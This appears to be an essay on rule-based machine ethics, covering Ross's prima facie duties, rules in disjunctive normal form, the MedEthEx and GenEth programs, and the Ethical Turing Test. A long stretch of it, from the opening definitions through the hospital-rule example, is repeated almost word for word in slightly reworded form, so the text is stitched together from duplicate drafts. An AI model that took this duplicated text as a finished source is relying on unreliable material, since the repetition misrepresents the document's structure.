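# Rule-based machine ethics: putting moral decision rules into plain language, and the problem of rules too complex to understand

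## What symbolic machine ethics is and what "understandable" can mean

Machine ethics is the branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to build computer systems that act, or advise people to act, in morally acceptable ways. Symbolic machine ethics does this with explicit rules. A researcher writes a statement of the conditions under which one action is better than another, or has the computer learn one from examples. Anyone with access to the program can read that statement, so many researchers treat symbolic systems as the understandable kind of AI, and much of the case for building them depends on this view.

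A medical example shows what such a rule has to do. In *An Approach to Computing Ethics*, Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006) describe a patient who refuses an antibiotic because of long-standing religious beliefs that forbid medication. The drug is almost certain to cure an infection that will otherwise probably kill him. They think the healthcare worker should accept his decision as final rather than try again to change his mind, because he is a competent adult, the decision concerns his own body, and it is fully autonomous. By this they mean that he understands his situation and the likely result of refusing, and that neither outside pressure nor pain, medication or irrational fear is driving the choice. In another case, a man with incurable cancer refuses chemotherapy that would give him a few more months of relatively pain-free life, because he has convinced himself, against clear evidence,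 that he has no cancer. Here they think the doctor should try again to change his mind.

A program that advises on such cases, like MedEthEx, which they built, needs to be told when a patient's freedom outweighs the patient's health and when it doesn't, not just that both matter. Researchers are still working on this problem. *Weighted Assumption Based Argumentation to reason about ethical principles and actions* (2025) considers nearly the same dilemma, with a care robot instead of a healthcare worker and a patient who refuses the medicine it brings.

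### Rules and weights

Symbolic AI reasons with explicit statements and rules. A decision rule formally states the conditions under which the system counts an action as right, permitted or preferable. Training a neural network instead adjusts a very large number of numerical weights until the network's outputs match the examples. Whatever the network has learned about patients who refuse treatment is spread across those weights, so a doctor or regulator cannot find a rule such as "a competent adult may refuse treatment" in it and object to that rule.

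Readable rules have drawbacks, which *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (Charisi, Dennis and colleagues, 2017) describes. With symbolic methods, designers choose a fixed ethical theory before they deploy the system, and engineers can check in advance whether its behaviour conforms to that theory. But these methods suit limited domains whose situations the designers can predict. Programmers have to give an abstract term such as "harm" one restricted meaning and code every piece of common sense by hand. The paper cites a thought experiment in which a machine is unsure whether the ethical thing is to kill people or to bake them a cake. No moral philosopher would spend time on that question, but a machine without the relevant background knowledge cannot settle it. Learned systems avoid some of this work and may cope better with unforeseen situations, though it is hard to certify that they meet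 any given requirement. They are not neutral between moral theories either, since a designer who gives a system data about consequences and none about motives favours theories that judge actions by their consequences.

Most AI in use today is neural, and symbolic ethics survives mainly as a research programme. *Computational Machine Ethics* (Zhong, Song and colleagues, 2025) found that logic-based methods, best known for their transparency, are still prevalent among systems that start from stated moral principles, but that few have been fully implemented for real-life situations. Researchers must encode all the relevant knowledge by hand, and nearly half of the papers that start from stated principles contained no evaluation. Zhong and colleagues would like to see hybrids, in which learning from data supplements explicit principles. The lack of working systems matters for readability because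 the rules that researchers present as readable tend to come from prototypes built for one narrow dilemma. A rule that had to handle the ordinary range of situations in a hospital might look quite different.

### The gap that Ross left

If a single principle settled every moral question, the decision rule would be short. Anderson and colleagues wrote a program with such a rule, called JEREMY after the utilitarian philosopher Jeremy Bentham. The user estimates how much pleasure or displeasure an action would bring each person affected, on a scale from 2 to –2, and how likely it is, as 0.8, 0.5 or 0.2. JEREMY multiplies the two figures for each person, adds up the results and recommends the action with the highest total. A very pleasurable outcome that is somewhat likely adds 1 (2 × 0.5), and a very displeasurable one that is not very likely subtracts 0.4 (2 × 0.2). A child could apply this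 rule, but most ethicists reject it because adding up pleasure in this way could permit killing one unimportant person to save five important ones. The rule's simplicity makes this fault easy to find but is not evidence that the rule is right.

The usual alternative in this literature comes from the Oxford philosopher W. D. Ross. Ross (1930), in *The Right and the Good*, held that several kinds of moral consideration count in their own right and that none of them always wins. He called them prima facie duties. A prima facie duty is an obligation that holds unless a stronger one overrides it in the case at hand. His list, which he did not claim was complete, has seven entries:

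- fidelity (keeping promises)
- reparation (making up for wrongs one has done)
- gratitude
- justice
- beneficence (doing good to others)
- self-improvement
- non-maleficence (not harming others)

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross* (2010) gives a shorter list of five duties that leaves out justice and self-improvement, which Ross himself included in a general duty to produce good.

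A prima facie duty, as Ross meant the term, remains real even when another duty outweighs it. He admitted that the label is slightly misleading, because it suggests a duty that may turn out on inspection to be an illusion. Suppose I have promised to meet a friend for some trivial purpose, and on the way I could help the victims of an accident. I should help them, but my promise still counts, so I ought to make it up to my friend.

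Ross gave no method for working out which duty takes priority when duties conflict. He imagined a choice between keeping a promise, which would produce 1,000 units of good for one person, and breaking it to produce 1,001 units for someone else. He thought it plain that one extra unit does not justify breaking the promise and that a much greater difference might. He did not say how much greater, and he did not think anyone could. When an act is right in one respect and wrong in another, he wrote, "there is no principle by which we can draw the conclusion" about it as a whole. He compared the judgement to deciding how beautiful a poem is, which nobody does by calculating from its separate merits and defects. He did say that the duty not to harm people is generally stricter than the duty to help them, and that promises, reparation and gratitude carry a great deal of weight, but for everything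 else he quoted Aristotle's remark that "the decision rests with perception."

To Anderson and colleagues this is a serious defect. If one duty makes an action right and another makes it wrong, and intuition alone decides between them, then people can justify whatever they feel like doing by calling the convenient duty the stronger one. Ross had a partial reply. A rival who believes only in producing as much good as possible must still choose at times between, say, more knowledge and more pleasure, and has nothing but opinion to go on either. That seems right as far as it goes, but it shows only that the gap is a common one. A programmer has to fill it with something, because a symbolic program has no trained moral perception to consult. So the decision rule has to go exactly where Ross put judgement. His duties are short and anyone can understand "keep your promises"; the length and the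 tangles, if there are any, come from the conditions under which one duty gives way to another. (Whether a correct set of such conditions exists at all is a separate question, on which philosophers disagree.)

### Clauses joined by "or"

Many symbolic systems state these conditions in a standard form that has an everyday equivalent. Imagine a swimming pool with this rule at the door: a child may come in if the child is at least eight and can swim 25 metres, or if an adult comes along. In a more formal notation:

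(at least eight AND swims 25 metres) OR (with an adult)

Each bracket is a clause, a set of conditions that is enough for the verdict if all of them are met. Adding a condition with "and" makes a clause harder to satisfy, while adding a clause with "or" gives the child another way to qualify. A nine-year-old who swims well may enter alone, and a six-year-old who cannot swim may enter with her father. A nine-year-old who cannot swim and comes alone may not enter, because he meets only half the conditions in one clause and none in the other.

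Logicians call this shape disjunctive normal form, in which clauses are joined by "or" and the conditions within each clause are joined by "and". Any rule over yes-or-no conditions can be written this way. In the worst case, one lists every combination of facts that should lead to a yes and makes each combination a clause.

Anderson and colleagues sum up the rule that MedEthEx learned in one English sentence, and it goes into the same form. A healthcare worker should challenge a refusal if it is not fully autonomous and accepting it would either do some harm or deny the patient a great benefit. Written out as clauses:

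(not fully autonomous AND some harm) OR (not fully autonomous AND great benefit lost)

The man who refuses the antibiotic on religious grounds satisfies neither clause because his decision is fully autonomous, so the worker accepts it. The man who denies having cancer satisfies the clause about harm.

### Four properties of a rule

People who call a rule like this understandable may mean any of several things. Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi (2020) say in *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics* that they use "explainability", "interpretability" and "comprehensibility" interchangeably, as others do. It helps to distinguish four properties.

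A rule is *explicit* if it appears somewhere in the system as a rule. In *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, a survey of 48 systems, Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020) use the word in this sense for explicit ethical agents, which are machines whose moral premises can be found directly in their programming or reasoning. An aircraft's autopilot is not an explicit ethical agent because its software contains no moral premises, even though its designers took great care over the passengers' safety.

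A rule is *verbalisable* if someone can put it into ordinary language. Most explicit rules are, but a condition such as "feature 17 exceeds 0.42" cannot be put into ordinary language until someone explains what feature 17 measures.

The wording is *faithful* if it gives the same verdict as the system in every case the system covers. "Children may come in with an adult" is true of the pool but unfaithful as a statement of the whole rule, because it would exclude the nine-year-old swimmer. "Respect the patient's refusal" is an unfaithful summary of the medical rule in the same way.

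Finally, a rule is *comprehensible* if a person can use it: apply it to new cases, check whether it has the consequences its designers wanted, and criticise it where it does not. Reading it through without difficulty is not enough. An invented hospital rule will show the difference. The staff should ask a refusing patient again if

- the harm would be severe, the patient is in pain, and the patient does not understand the illness; or
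- the harm would be severe, the patient is not in pain but does understand the illness, and the family opposes the refusal; or
- the matter is urgent, the patient does not understand the illness, and the family does not oppose the refusal; or
- the matter is urgent, the patient is in pain, and the family opposes the refusal.

In every other case they should accept the refusal.

This rule is explicit and in plain English, and if the hospital's program contains these four clauses, the English is faithful to it. Each line also sounds like something a reasonable committee might have agreed on. But the rule gives a backwards result for a patient who faces severe harm, is not in pain, and has a family that opposes the refusal. If he understands his illness, the staff should ask him again. If he does not understand it, none of the four lines applies and the staff should leave him alone, even though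 his failure to understand is a reason to talk to him again. I suspect few readers would notice this fault on a first reading, since it is not in any single line and appears only when one compares how all four apply to the same patient.

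## What symbolic machine ethics is and what "understandable" can mean

Machine ethics is the branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to build computer systems that act, or advise people to act, in morally acceptable ways. Symbolic machine ethics does this with explicit rules that state when one action is better than another. Researchers write these rules or have the computer learn them from examples. Anyone with access to the program can read the rules, so many researchers treat symbolic systems as the understandable kind of AI, and much of the argument for building them depends on this.

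Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006), in *An Approach to Computing Ethics*, give a medical example of what such a rule has to decide. A patient refuses an antibiotic that would almost certainly cure an infection likely to kill him otherwise, because his long-standing religious beliefs forbid medication. They think the healthcare worker should accept his decision as final rather than try again to change his mind, because he is a competent adult, the decision concerns his own body, and it is fully autonomous. By this they mean that he understands his situation and the likely result of refusing, and that his choice isn't driven by outside pressure, pain, medication or irrational fear. In a second case, a man with incurable cancer refuses chemotherapy that would give him a few more months, relatively free of pain, because he has convinced himself, against clear evidence, that he doesn't have cancer.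 They think the doctor should try again to change his mind.

A patient's freedom and health both matter, so a program that advises on such cases (they built one, MedEthEx) needs a statement of when one outweighs the other. The field still faces this problem. *Weighted Assumption Based Argumentation to reason about ethical principles and actions* (2025) presents nearly the same dilemma, with a care robot in place of the healthcare worker and a patient who refuses the medicine it brings.

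### Rules and weights

Symbolic AI reasons with explicit statements and rules. A decision rule formally states the conditions under which the system counts an action as right, permitted or preferable. Training a neural network instead adjusts a very large number of numerical weights until the network's outputs match the examples. Whatever the network has learned about patients who refuse treatment is spread across those weights, so it has no line stating that "a competent adult may refuse treatment" to which a doctor or regulator could object.

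Readable rules have drawbacks, which *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (Charisi, Dennis and colleagues, 2017) describes. With symbolic methods, designers choose an ethical theory before deployment, the theory stays fixed, and engineers can check in advance whether the system's behaviour conforms to it. But these methods suit limited domains whose situations the designers can predict. Designers must give an abstract term such as "harm" one restricted meaning and code every piece of common sense by hand. The paper cites a thought experiment in which a machine cannot determine whether the ethical thing is to kill people or to bake them a cake. Moral philosophers would not spend time on this question, but a machine without the relevant background knowledge cannot answer it. Learned systems avoid some of this work and may cope better with unforeseen situations, though it is hard to certify that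 they meet any given requirement. They are not neutral between moral theories either, since a designer who gives a system data about consequences but none about motives favours theories that judge actions by their consequences.

Most AI in use today is neural, and symbolic ethics survives mainly as a research programme. Zhong, Song and colleagues (2025) surveyed the field in *Computational Machine Ethics* and found that logic-based methods are still prevalent among systems that start from stated moral principles, with transparency as their best-known strength. They also found few complete implementations for real-life situations. Researchers must encode all the relevant knowledge by hand, and nearly half of the papers that start from stated principles contained no evaluation. Zhong and colleagues would like to see hybrids that supplement explicit principles with learning from data. The lack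 of working systems matters for readability because the rules that researchers present as readable tend to come from prototypes for one narrow dilemma, and a rule that covered the cases in an ordinary week at a hospital might look quite different.

### The gap that Ross left

If a single principle settled every moral question, the decision rule could be short. Anderson and colleagues wrote an earlier program, JEREMY, that uses one principle, taken from the utilitarian philosopher Jeremy Bentham. The user estimates how much pleasure or displeasure an action would bring each person it affects, on a scale from 2 to –2, and how likely that is, as 0.8, 0.5 or 0.2. JEREMY multiplies the two figures for each person, adds up the results and recommends the action with the highest total. A very pleasurable outcome that is somewhat likely adds 2 × 0.5 = 1, and a very displeasurable one that is not very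 likely subtracts 2 × 0.2 = 0.4. The rule is simple enough for a child to apply, but most ethicists reject it because adding up pleasure in this way could permit killing one unimportant person to save five important ones. The rule's simplicity makes this fault easy to find but is not evidence that the rule is right.

The usual alternative in this literature comes from the Oxford philosopher W. D. Ross. Ross (1930), in *The Right and the Good*, held that several kinds of moral consideration count in their own right and that none of them always wins. He called them prima facie duties. A prima facie duty is an obligation that holds unless a stronger one overrides it in the case at hand. His list, which he did not claim was complete, has seven entries:

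- fidelity (keeping promises)
- reparation (making up for wrongs one has done)
- gratitude
- justice
- beneficence (doing good to others)
- self-improvement
- non-maleficence (not harming others)

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross* (2010) has a shorter list of five duties. It leaves out justice and self-improvement, which Ross included in a general duty to produce good.

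A prima facie duty, in Ross's sense, remains real even when another duty outweighs it. Ross admitted that the label is slightly misleading, because it suggests a duty that may turn out to be an illusion. Suppose a woman has promised to meet a friend for some trivial purpose, and on the way she could help the victims of an accident. She should help them, but her promise still counts, so she ought to make it up to the friend.

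Ross gave no method for working out which duty should take priority when duties conflict. He imagined a choice between keeping a promise, which would produce 1,000 units of good for one person, and breaking it to produce 1,001 units for someone else. He thought it plain that one extra unit does not justify breaking the promise and that a much greater difference might. He did not say how much greater, and he did not think anyone could lay down a rule for it. When an act is right in one respect and wrong in another, he wrote, "there is no principle by which we can draw the conclusion" about it as a whole. He compared the judgement to deciding how beautiful a poem is, which nobody does by calculating from its separate merits and defects. He did say that the duty not to harm people is generally stricter than the duty to help them, and that keeping promises, making amends and showing gratitude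 carry a great deal of weight. For the rest he quoted Aristotle: "The decision rests with perception."

To Anderson and colleagues this is a serious defect. If one duty makes an action right and another makes it wrong, and intuition alone decides between them, then people can justify whatever they feel like doing by calling the convenient duty the stronger one. Ross had a partial reply. A rival who believes only in producing as much good as possible must still choose at times between, say, more knowledge and more pleasure, and has nothing but opinion to go on either. That seems right as far as it goes, but it shows only that the gap is a common one. A programmer has to fill it with something, because a symbolic program has no trained moral perception to consult. So the decision rule has to go exactly where Ross put judgement. His duties are short, and anyone can understand "keep your promises";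 the length and the tangles, if there are any, come from the conditions under which one duty gives way to another. (Whether a correct set of such conditions exists at all is a separate question, on which philosophers disagree.)

### Clauses joined by "or"

Many symbolic systems state these conditions in a standard form that has an everyday equivalent. Imagine a swimming pool with this rule at the door: a child may come in if the child is at least eight and can swim 25 metres, or if an adult comes along. In a more formal notation:

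(at least eight AND swims 25 metres) OR (with an adult)

Each bracket is a clause, a set of conditions that together are enough for the verdict. Each "and" adds a condition to a clause, while each "or" adds another clause that can let the child in. A nine-year-old who swims well may enter alone. A six-year-old who cannot swim may enter with her father. A nine-year-old who cannot swim and comes alone may not enter, because he meets only one of the two conditions in the swimming clause.

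A rule of this shape, with clauses joined by "or" and the conditions within each clause joined by "and", is in what logicians call disjunctive normal form. Any rule over yes-or-no conditions can be written this way. In the worst case, this takes a separate clause for every combination of facts that should lead to a yes.

Anderson and colleagues sum up the rule that MedEthEx learned in one English sentence, and it goes into the same form. A healthcare worker should challenge a refusal if it is not fully autonomous and accepting it would either do some harm or cost the patient a great benefit. As clauses:

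(not fully autonomous AND some harm) OR (not fully autonomous AND great benefit lost)

The man who refuses the antibiotic on religious grounds satisfies neither clause because his decision is fully autonomous, so the worker accepts it. The man who denies having cancer satisfies the clause about harm.

### Four properties of a rule

People who call a rule like this understandable may mean different things. Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi (2020) say in *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics* that they use "explainability", "interpretability" and "comprehensibility" interchangeably. It helps to distinguish four properties.

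A rule is *explicit* if it is represented somewhere in the system as a rule. In *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, a survey of 48 systems, Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020) use the word in this sense for explicit ethical agents, which are machines whose moral premises can be found directly in their programming or reasoning. An aircraft's autopilot is not an explicit ethical agent because its software contains no moral premises, even though its designers took great care over passengers' safety.

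A rule is *verbalisable* if someone can put it into ordinary language. Most explicit rules are, but translating a condition such as "feature 17 exceeds 0.42" requires knowing what feature 17 measures.

The wording is *faithful* if it gives the same verdict as the system in every case the system covers. "Children may come in with an adult" is true of the pool, but it is unfaithful as a statement of the whole rule because it would exclude the nine-year-old swimmer. "Respect the patient's refusal" is unfaithful to the medical rule in the same way.

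Finally, a rule is *comprehensible* if a person can use it: apply it to new cases, check whether it has the consequences its designers wanted, and criticise it where it does not. Reading it through without difficulty is not enough. An invented hospital rule will show the difference. The staff should ask a refusing patient again if

- the harm would be severe, the patient is in pain, and the patient does not understand the illness; or
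- the harm would be severe, the patient is not in pain but does understand the illness, and the family opposes the refusal; or
- the matter is urgent, the patient does not understand the illness, and the family does not oppose the refusal; or
- the matter is urgent, the patient is in pain, and the family opposes the refusal.

In every other case they should accept the refusal.

This rule is explicit and in plain English, and the English is faithful if the hospital's program contains these four clauses. But the rule gives a backwards result for a patient who faces severe harm, is not in pain, and whose family opposes the refusal. Under the rule, the staff should ask him again if he understands his illness but leave him alone if he doesn't, because then none of the four lines applies. Yet a failure to understand is a reason to talk to him again. Few people would notice this fault on a first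 reading, because each line sounds like something a reasonable committee might have agreed on, and the fault appears only when one compares what all four lines do with the same patient.

Five yes-or-no facts about a patient allow only 32 combinations, so someone could check them all by hand in fifteen minutes and find the flaw. Twenty facts allow over a million. Whether a rule is understandable also depends on the reader. Charisi and colleagues point out that designers, users and regulators all need assurance about a system's ethical behaviour, but in different forms. An engineer may easily follow a page of clauses that a patient's family could not understand.

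### The claim that logical rules are comprehensible by nature

Writers on machine ethics often expect rules to be comprehensible because they are written in logic. Dyoub and colleagues write that "logic rules are easily comprehensible by humans". They make the same claim about inductive logic programming, a kind of machine learning that produces logical rules from examples marked true or false. They write that the learned rules "are logic programs, so they are comprehensible by humans".

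Their first reason is that ethicists have always stated their theories and dilemmas as explicit propositions, which makes logic a natural way to express them. Another is that people can analyse and adjust a learned set of rules, whereas neither experts nor laypeople can verify how a black-box model reached a decision. Dyoub and colleagues hold that even verified good behaviour does not justify trust in a machine unless the machine can also explain its decisions.

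Much of this argument is sound. A doctor who dislikes a symbolic system's verdict can find the clause responsible and have someone change it, and a neural network offers nothing comparable. But the argument rests on the rule being explicit, and the word "so" introduces a much broader conclusion about what a person can do with the rule. That inference seems harmless in the swimming pool example, but it fails after only four clauses in the hospital rule, which has the same logical form.

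A rule can be far easier to inspect than a neural network and still be too complex for anyone to judge whether it is right. A defender could answer that comprehensibility is relative, and that four clauses, or even four hundred, are easier to inspect than a billion weights. That is hard to dispute, but it is a rather weak defence because it doesn't show that people can understand the rule well enough to judge it. The stronger claim, that a moral rule is comprehensible because it is in logical form, needs testing. Whether it holds depends on how long and complicated such rules become when they describe a system's decisions accurately, and on how much of them people can follow.

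## Learning from judged cases when one duty outweighs another

MedEthEx uses a rule short enough to work through by hand. To produce it, Anderson and colleagues gave a learning program four cases in which they believed ethicists agree about what a healthcare worker should do, and the program found a set of conditions that fits all four. This rule should be comprehensible if any learned moral rule is, because it has only four clauses and involves three duties and two possible actions.

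The method follows the philosopher John Rawls's idea of reflective equilibrium, which means repeatedly adjusting general principles and judgements about particular cases to fit each other. Ethicists judge some cases, the program generalises from them, and the ethicists check the resulting rule against further cases and correct it where it goes wrong. The program can learn only what ethicists agree about. That is partly why Anderson and colleagues chose medical ethics, where they thought agreement was more common than in other fields. They also replaced Ross's seven duties with the four principles of biomedical ethics proposed by Tom Beauchamp and James Childress. Three of these, nonmaleficence, beneficence and respect for autonomy, bear on a patient who refuses treatment. The fourth is justice. The researchers took the right answers for the cases from the work of two bioethicists, Allen Buchanan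 and Dan Brock, and from the project's own ethicist.

### Scoring the cases

The healthcare worker can either accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. Each action gets a score for each duty, from –2 for a serious violation to +2 for the greatest satisfaction. For nonmaleficence, –2 means the action will probably cause the patient severe harm that the worker could have prevented, and +2 means it will probably prevent severe harm. Beneficence is scored in the same way, but for improvements to the patient's quality of life. For autonomy, trying again always scores –1. Accepting scores +2 if the worker believes the patient's decision is fully autonomous, and +1 if not.

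Cases therefore differ only in how much harm is at stake (none, some or severe), how much benefit is at stake (none, some or a lot) and whether the decision is fully autonomous. That makes 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 possible cases.

Four of the 18 served as training cases, including the man who refuses an antibiotic on religious grounds and the man who denies that he has cancer. In the third, a patient with a virus that has to run its course refuses a medicine that could only relieve some of his symptoms, because he has heard false rumours that it is unsafe. His decision is less than fully autonomous, but so little is at stake that the doctor should accept it. In the fourth, a patient refuses simple, safe surgery for a very large noncancerous growth on his face. Other people have repeatedly rejected him because of the growth, and he has resigned himself to being an outcast. His doctor is convinced that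 the refusal comes from depression and that the operation could vastly improve his life, so the doctor should try again to change his mind.

The program calculates duty differentials by subtracting the other action's scores from those of the preferable action. In the antibiotic case, accepting scores –2, –2 and +2, while trying again scores +2, +2 and –1, so the differentials are –4, –4 and 3. Accepting is right here even though two of the three duties weigh against it as heavily as possible.

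| Patient refuses | Right action | Nonmaleficence | Beneficence | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| antibiotic, on religious grounds | accept | –4 | –4 | 3 |
| medicine for symptoms, because of rumours | accept | 0 | –2 | 2 |
| chemotherapy, denying the cancer | try again | 2 | 2 | –2 |
| facial surgery, out of resignation | try again | 0 | 4 | –2 |

A lot of moral judgement goes into these numbers before any learning starts. Suppose the doctor decided that the man with the growth was not depressed, but had thought about surgery and didn't want it. Accepting his decision would then score +2 for autonomy instead of +1, and under the finished rule that one point would change the right action from trying again to accepting, however much the surgery would help him. MedEthEx has an interface that converts the user's answers to questions into scores, but someone still has to judge, without help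 from the rule, whether a man is depressed or has made up his mind.

### Raising the lower bounds

MedEthEx learned its rule by inductive logic programming. The statement to learn was "Action 1 is preferable to Action 2", and the four judged cases were positive examples, for which the statement is true. Swapping the two actions in each case reverses all the signs and gives four negative examples: (4, 4, –3), (0, 2, –2), (–2, –2, 2) and (0, –4, 2). A successful rule covers every positive example and no negative one.

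Each clause of the rule sets a lower bound for each of the three differentials. A bound of –4, the lowest possible value, excludes nothing, so a clause with three such bounds would make every action preferable to every other. The program starts with such a clause and raises the bounds until the clause no longer covers any negative example. If this leaves a positive example uncovered, the program adds another clause and repeats the process.

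A clause that covers the antibiotic case, (–4, –4, 3), has to keep the bounds for nonmaleficence and beneficence at –4, since any higher bound would exclude the case itself. Only the autonomy bound can be raised, and it has to go up to 3 because two of the negative examples have an autonomy differential of 2. For the man who denies his cancer, (2, 2, –2), a nonmaleficence bound of 1 excludes three of the negative examples, and an autonomy bound of –2 excludes the other, (4, 4, –3).

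The complete rule makes an action preferable to the alternative if its differentials satisfy any of these clauses:

1. autonomy ≥ 3
2. nonmaleficence ≥ –1 and beneficence ≥ –3 and autonomy ≥ –1
3. nonmaleficence ≥ 1 and autonomy ≥ –2
4. beneficence ≥ 3 and autonomy ≥ –2

(The program's own version also contains the bounds of –4, which have no effect.)

Clause 1 covers the nine cases where the patient's refusal is fully autonomous and the worker should accept it. Clause 2 covers two more cases where the worker should accept the refusal, because the patient faces no harm and would lose at most a small benefit. The worker should try again in the other seven cases. Clause 3 covers the six in which the patient faces some harm, and clause 4 covers the one in which he faces no harm but would lose a great benefit. Four judged cases were thus enough to settle the other 14, and the answers agree with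 the ethicists' views. Anderson and colleagues add that the rule supports Ross's belief that the duty not to harm is stricter than the duty to help, because any harm justifies trying again, while the loss of a benefit does so only if the benefit is large.

The rule can give strange results outside the 18 cases. All three bounds in clause 2 are negative, so an action that is worse than the alternative on every duty, by 1, 3 and 1 points, counts as preferable to it. The bounds are negative because the program keeps each one as low as the examples allow, assuming that any case not yet ruled out is positive. Such a case cannot arise in MedEthEx, where the autonomy differential is always 2 or 3 in one direction or the other. Anderson and colleagues call the range of cases that clause 2 covers "somewhat speculative" and expect later cases to correct it. They also note that other sets of clauses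 would fit the same cases. Someone who read only their one-sentence English version of the rule would have no reason to suspect any of this.

They chose this kind of learning because they wanted rules that did not assume how duties relate to one another. If one duty outweighs a second, and the second outweighs a third, nobody knows in advance whether the first must also outweigh the third. They argued that simple numerical weights could not express these relationships. Logical rules also let them check automatically that the clauses are consistent with every case.

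### Learning the duties as well as the rule

MedEthEx needed someone to specify which duties mattered and how fine a scale to use. *GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014) describes a later program that starts with neither. An ethicist enters a dilemma and then a series of cases, naming for each case the preferable action and the features that make a difference, such as harm or benefit. The program infers a duty to maximise any feature that only the preferable action has, and a duty to minimise any feature that only the other action has.

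The inference can go wrong, so an ethicist has to check it. In *GENETH*, an earlier paper on the program, Anderson and Anderson describe a system that reminds patients to take their medicine and must decide whether to notify an overseer when a patient refuses. In one case the medicine would only make the patient a little more comfortable, and the right action is not to notify. Because that action lacks the feature "benefit", GenEth proposed a duty to minimise benefit. The user rejected this, and GenEth switched to a duty to maximise benefit. That left no reason in the case not to notify, so the program prompted the user for another feature, and the user added respect for the patient's autonomy.

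Contradictions between cases add more detail. The next patient also refuses a medicine, but the medicine would eliminate debilitating symptoms, and the right action is to notify. On a scale from –1 to +1, this case and the previous one had the same scores for benefit and autonomy but opposite verdicts. GenEth flags such a pair, and the user has to change one of the verdicts, add a feature or widen a scale. Here the user widened the benefit scale to run from –2 to +2, so that a considerable benefit could score higher than a small one.

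In the next case, a patient who stands to gain a small benefit does not respond when reminded. The right action is to notify the overseer, who needs to know about this, but the scores matched those of the patient who refused the medicine for comfort. A wider scale would not have separated the two cases, because the benefit was equally small in both. Only the patient who refused had answered, so the user added interaction as a new feature, with a duty to maximise it. Accommodating this one case increased the rule from three clauses to four, and its longest clause from three conditions to four.

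### The driving principle

Anderson and Anderson demonstrated the full process by asking whether an automated system should take control of a car when the driver is speeding, drifting out of lane or about to hit something. They used six cases, with differentials for five duties.

| Situation | Right action | Preventing collision | Staying in lane | Driver's autonomy | Speed limit | Preventing imminent harm |
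|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver moves into a clear lane to avoid an object | leave control | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Driver weaves in and out of lane, nothing ahead | take control | 0 | 2 | –2 | 0 | 0 |
| Driver speeds to take a passenger to hospital | leave control | 0 | 0 | 2 | –2 | 2 |
| Driver brakes for a hay bale with a vehicle close behind | take control | 1 | 0 | –2 | 0 | 4 |
| Driver greatly exceeds the limit for no apparent reason | take control | 0 | 0 | –2 | 4 | 0 |
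| Driver has not braked for a person ahead | take control | 0 | 0 | –2 | 0 | 2 |

After the first case the whole rule was "driver's autonomy ≥ –1". The weaving driver split it into two clauses. The trip to the hospital brought in two new duties but left the rule as it was, because the existing clauses already gave the right answer. For the hay bale, the ethicist needed wider scales for collisions and harm, and the program needed a third clause. With all six cases, GenEth arrived at this principle, in which an action is preferable if

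- staying in lane ≥ 1; or
- preventing collision ≥ 1; or
- preventing imminent harm ≥ 1; or
- speed limit ≥ 1 and preventing imminent harm ≥ –1; or
- staying in lane ≥ –1 and driver's autonomy ≥ –1 and speed limit ≥ –1 and preventing imminent harm ≥ –1.

These clauses are easy to read, and most people would agree with each of them, but the principle they form can treat hitting a child as equal to swerving to avoid one. Suppose a driver swerves out of the lane to avoid a child, and the automated system would hold the car in its lane. The clause about lanes makes it preferable for the system to take control, while the clause about harm makes it preferable to leave the driver in control. When each of two actions is preferable to the other, GenEth counts them as equal.

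Anderson and Anderson acknowledge that six cases cannot cover everything a driving system might meet, and that more cases would probably refine the principle. Adding the case of the child would fix this particular fault by forcing another condition into the clause about lanes. Anderson and Anderson had already used an example with a single duty to explain why they treat verdicts on untested cases as provisional. In that example, the rule "differential ≥ –1" separates the one positive case from its negative, but it also makes an action preferable to another with exactly the same score. Only raising the bound to 1 removes the error. This error is easy to see, whereas finding the fault in the driving principle requires first thinking of the child.

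### The Ethical Turing Test

Anderson and Anderson devised an "Ethical Turing Test" to evaluate GenEth's principles, named after Alan Turing's proposal to judge machine intelligence by comparing a machine's answers with a person's. An ethicist and the machine are given the same dilemmas, and the machine passes if "a significant number" of its answers match the ethicist's, though Anderson and Anderson did not say what number would be significant.

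Five ethicists answered 28 multiple-choice questions about medication reminders, patients who refuse treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. Their answers matched the system's in 123 of 140 instances, or 88%. A majority agreed with the system on every question, and all five agreed with it on 17. Guessing between two options would have produced about 70 matches, so the system's principles capture some of the moral judgment these ethicists share.

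The 88% figure is less impressive than it first appears. One of the five ethicists belonged to the project and agreed with the system on all 28 questions. Without those answers, agreement falls to 95 out of 112, or 85%. Also, 60% of the questions were training cases, for which the principle was built to give the project's answer. An outside ethicist's agreement on a training case is useful evidence that the project judged the case as other ethicists would, but not that the principle extends correctly to new cases. Only 11 of the questions could test that. Only two of those were about assisted driving, one with a driver who is mildly speeding and one with a driver who brakes for a hay bale, and neither involves a conflict between staying in lane and someone's safety.

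Readers can also use the published numbers to work out how far the ethicists agreed with one another. The 17 mismatches fell on 11 dilemmas. The majority always sided with the system, so no dilemma had more than two mismatches, which means five had one dissenter and six had two. The project's ethicist never dissented, so the four outside ethicists were split evenly on those six dilemmas. Anderson and Anderson take the majorities as a sign of consensus, but six even splits out of 28 dilemmas seems like a lot for a method that is supposed to learn only from cases on which ethicists agree.

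Most of the disagreement concerned patients who refuse treatment, the dilemma for which the group had built MedEthEx. Anderson and Anderson respond that nobody is likely to leave such a sensitive subject to an autonomous system, and that agreement was clearer in the other three domains. They also expect better results from rewording the questions to emphasize the ethical features more. Rewording might remove misunderstandings, but it would also do part of the ethicists' work for them, since deciding which features of a situation matter is a large part of judging it.

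The ethicists compared verdicts, and nobody asked them to read a principle, predict its verdicts or look for faults in it. The test therefore doesn't show whether people can understand what GenEth learned.

### Learning from a company's code of ethics

Other researchers have applied inductive logic programming to written codes of conduct, where, unlike in MedEthEx, the rule already exists but is too vague to apply. Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi, in *Learning Answer Set Programming Rules For Ethical Machines*, quote a customer-service code that promises correspondence that is easy to understand, professional and accurate. An employee can agree with this code and still not know whether a particular email breaks it. They argue that experts cannot write out intermediate rules for every situation in advance, so a program should learn them from judged examples.

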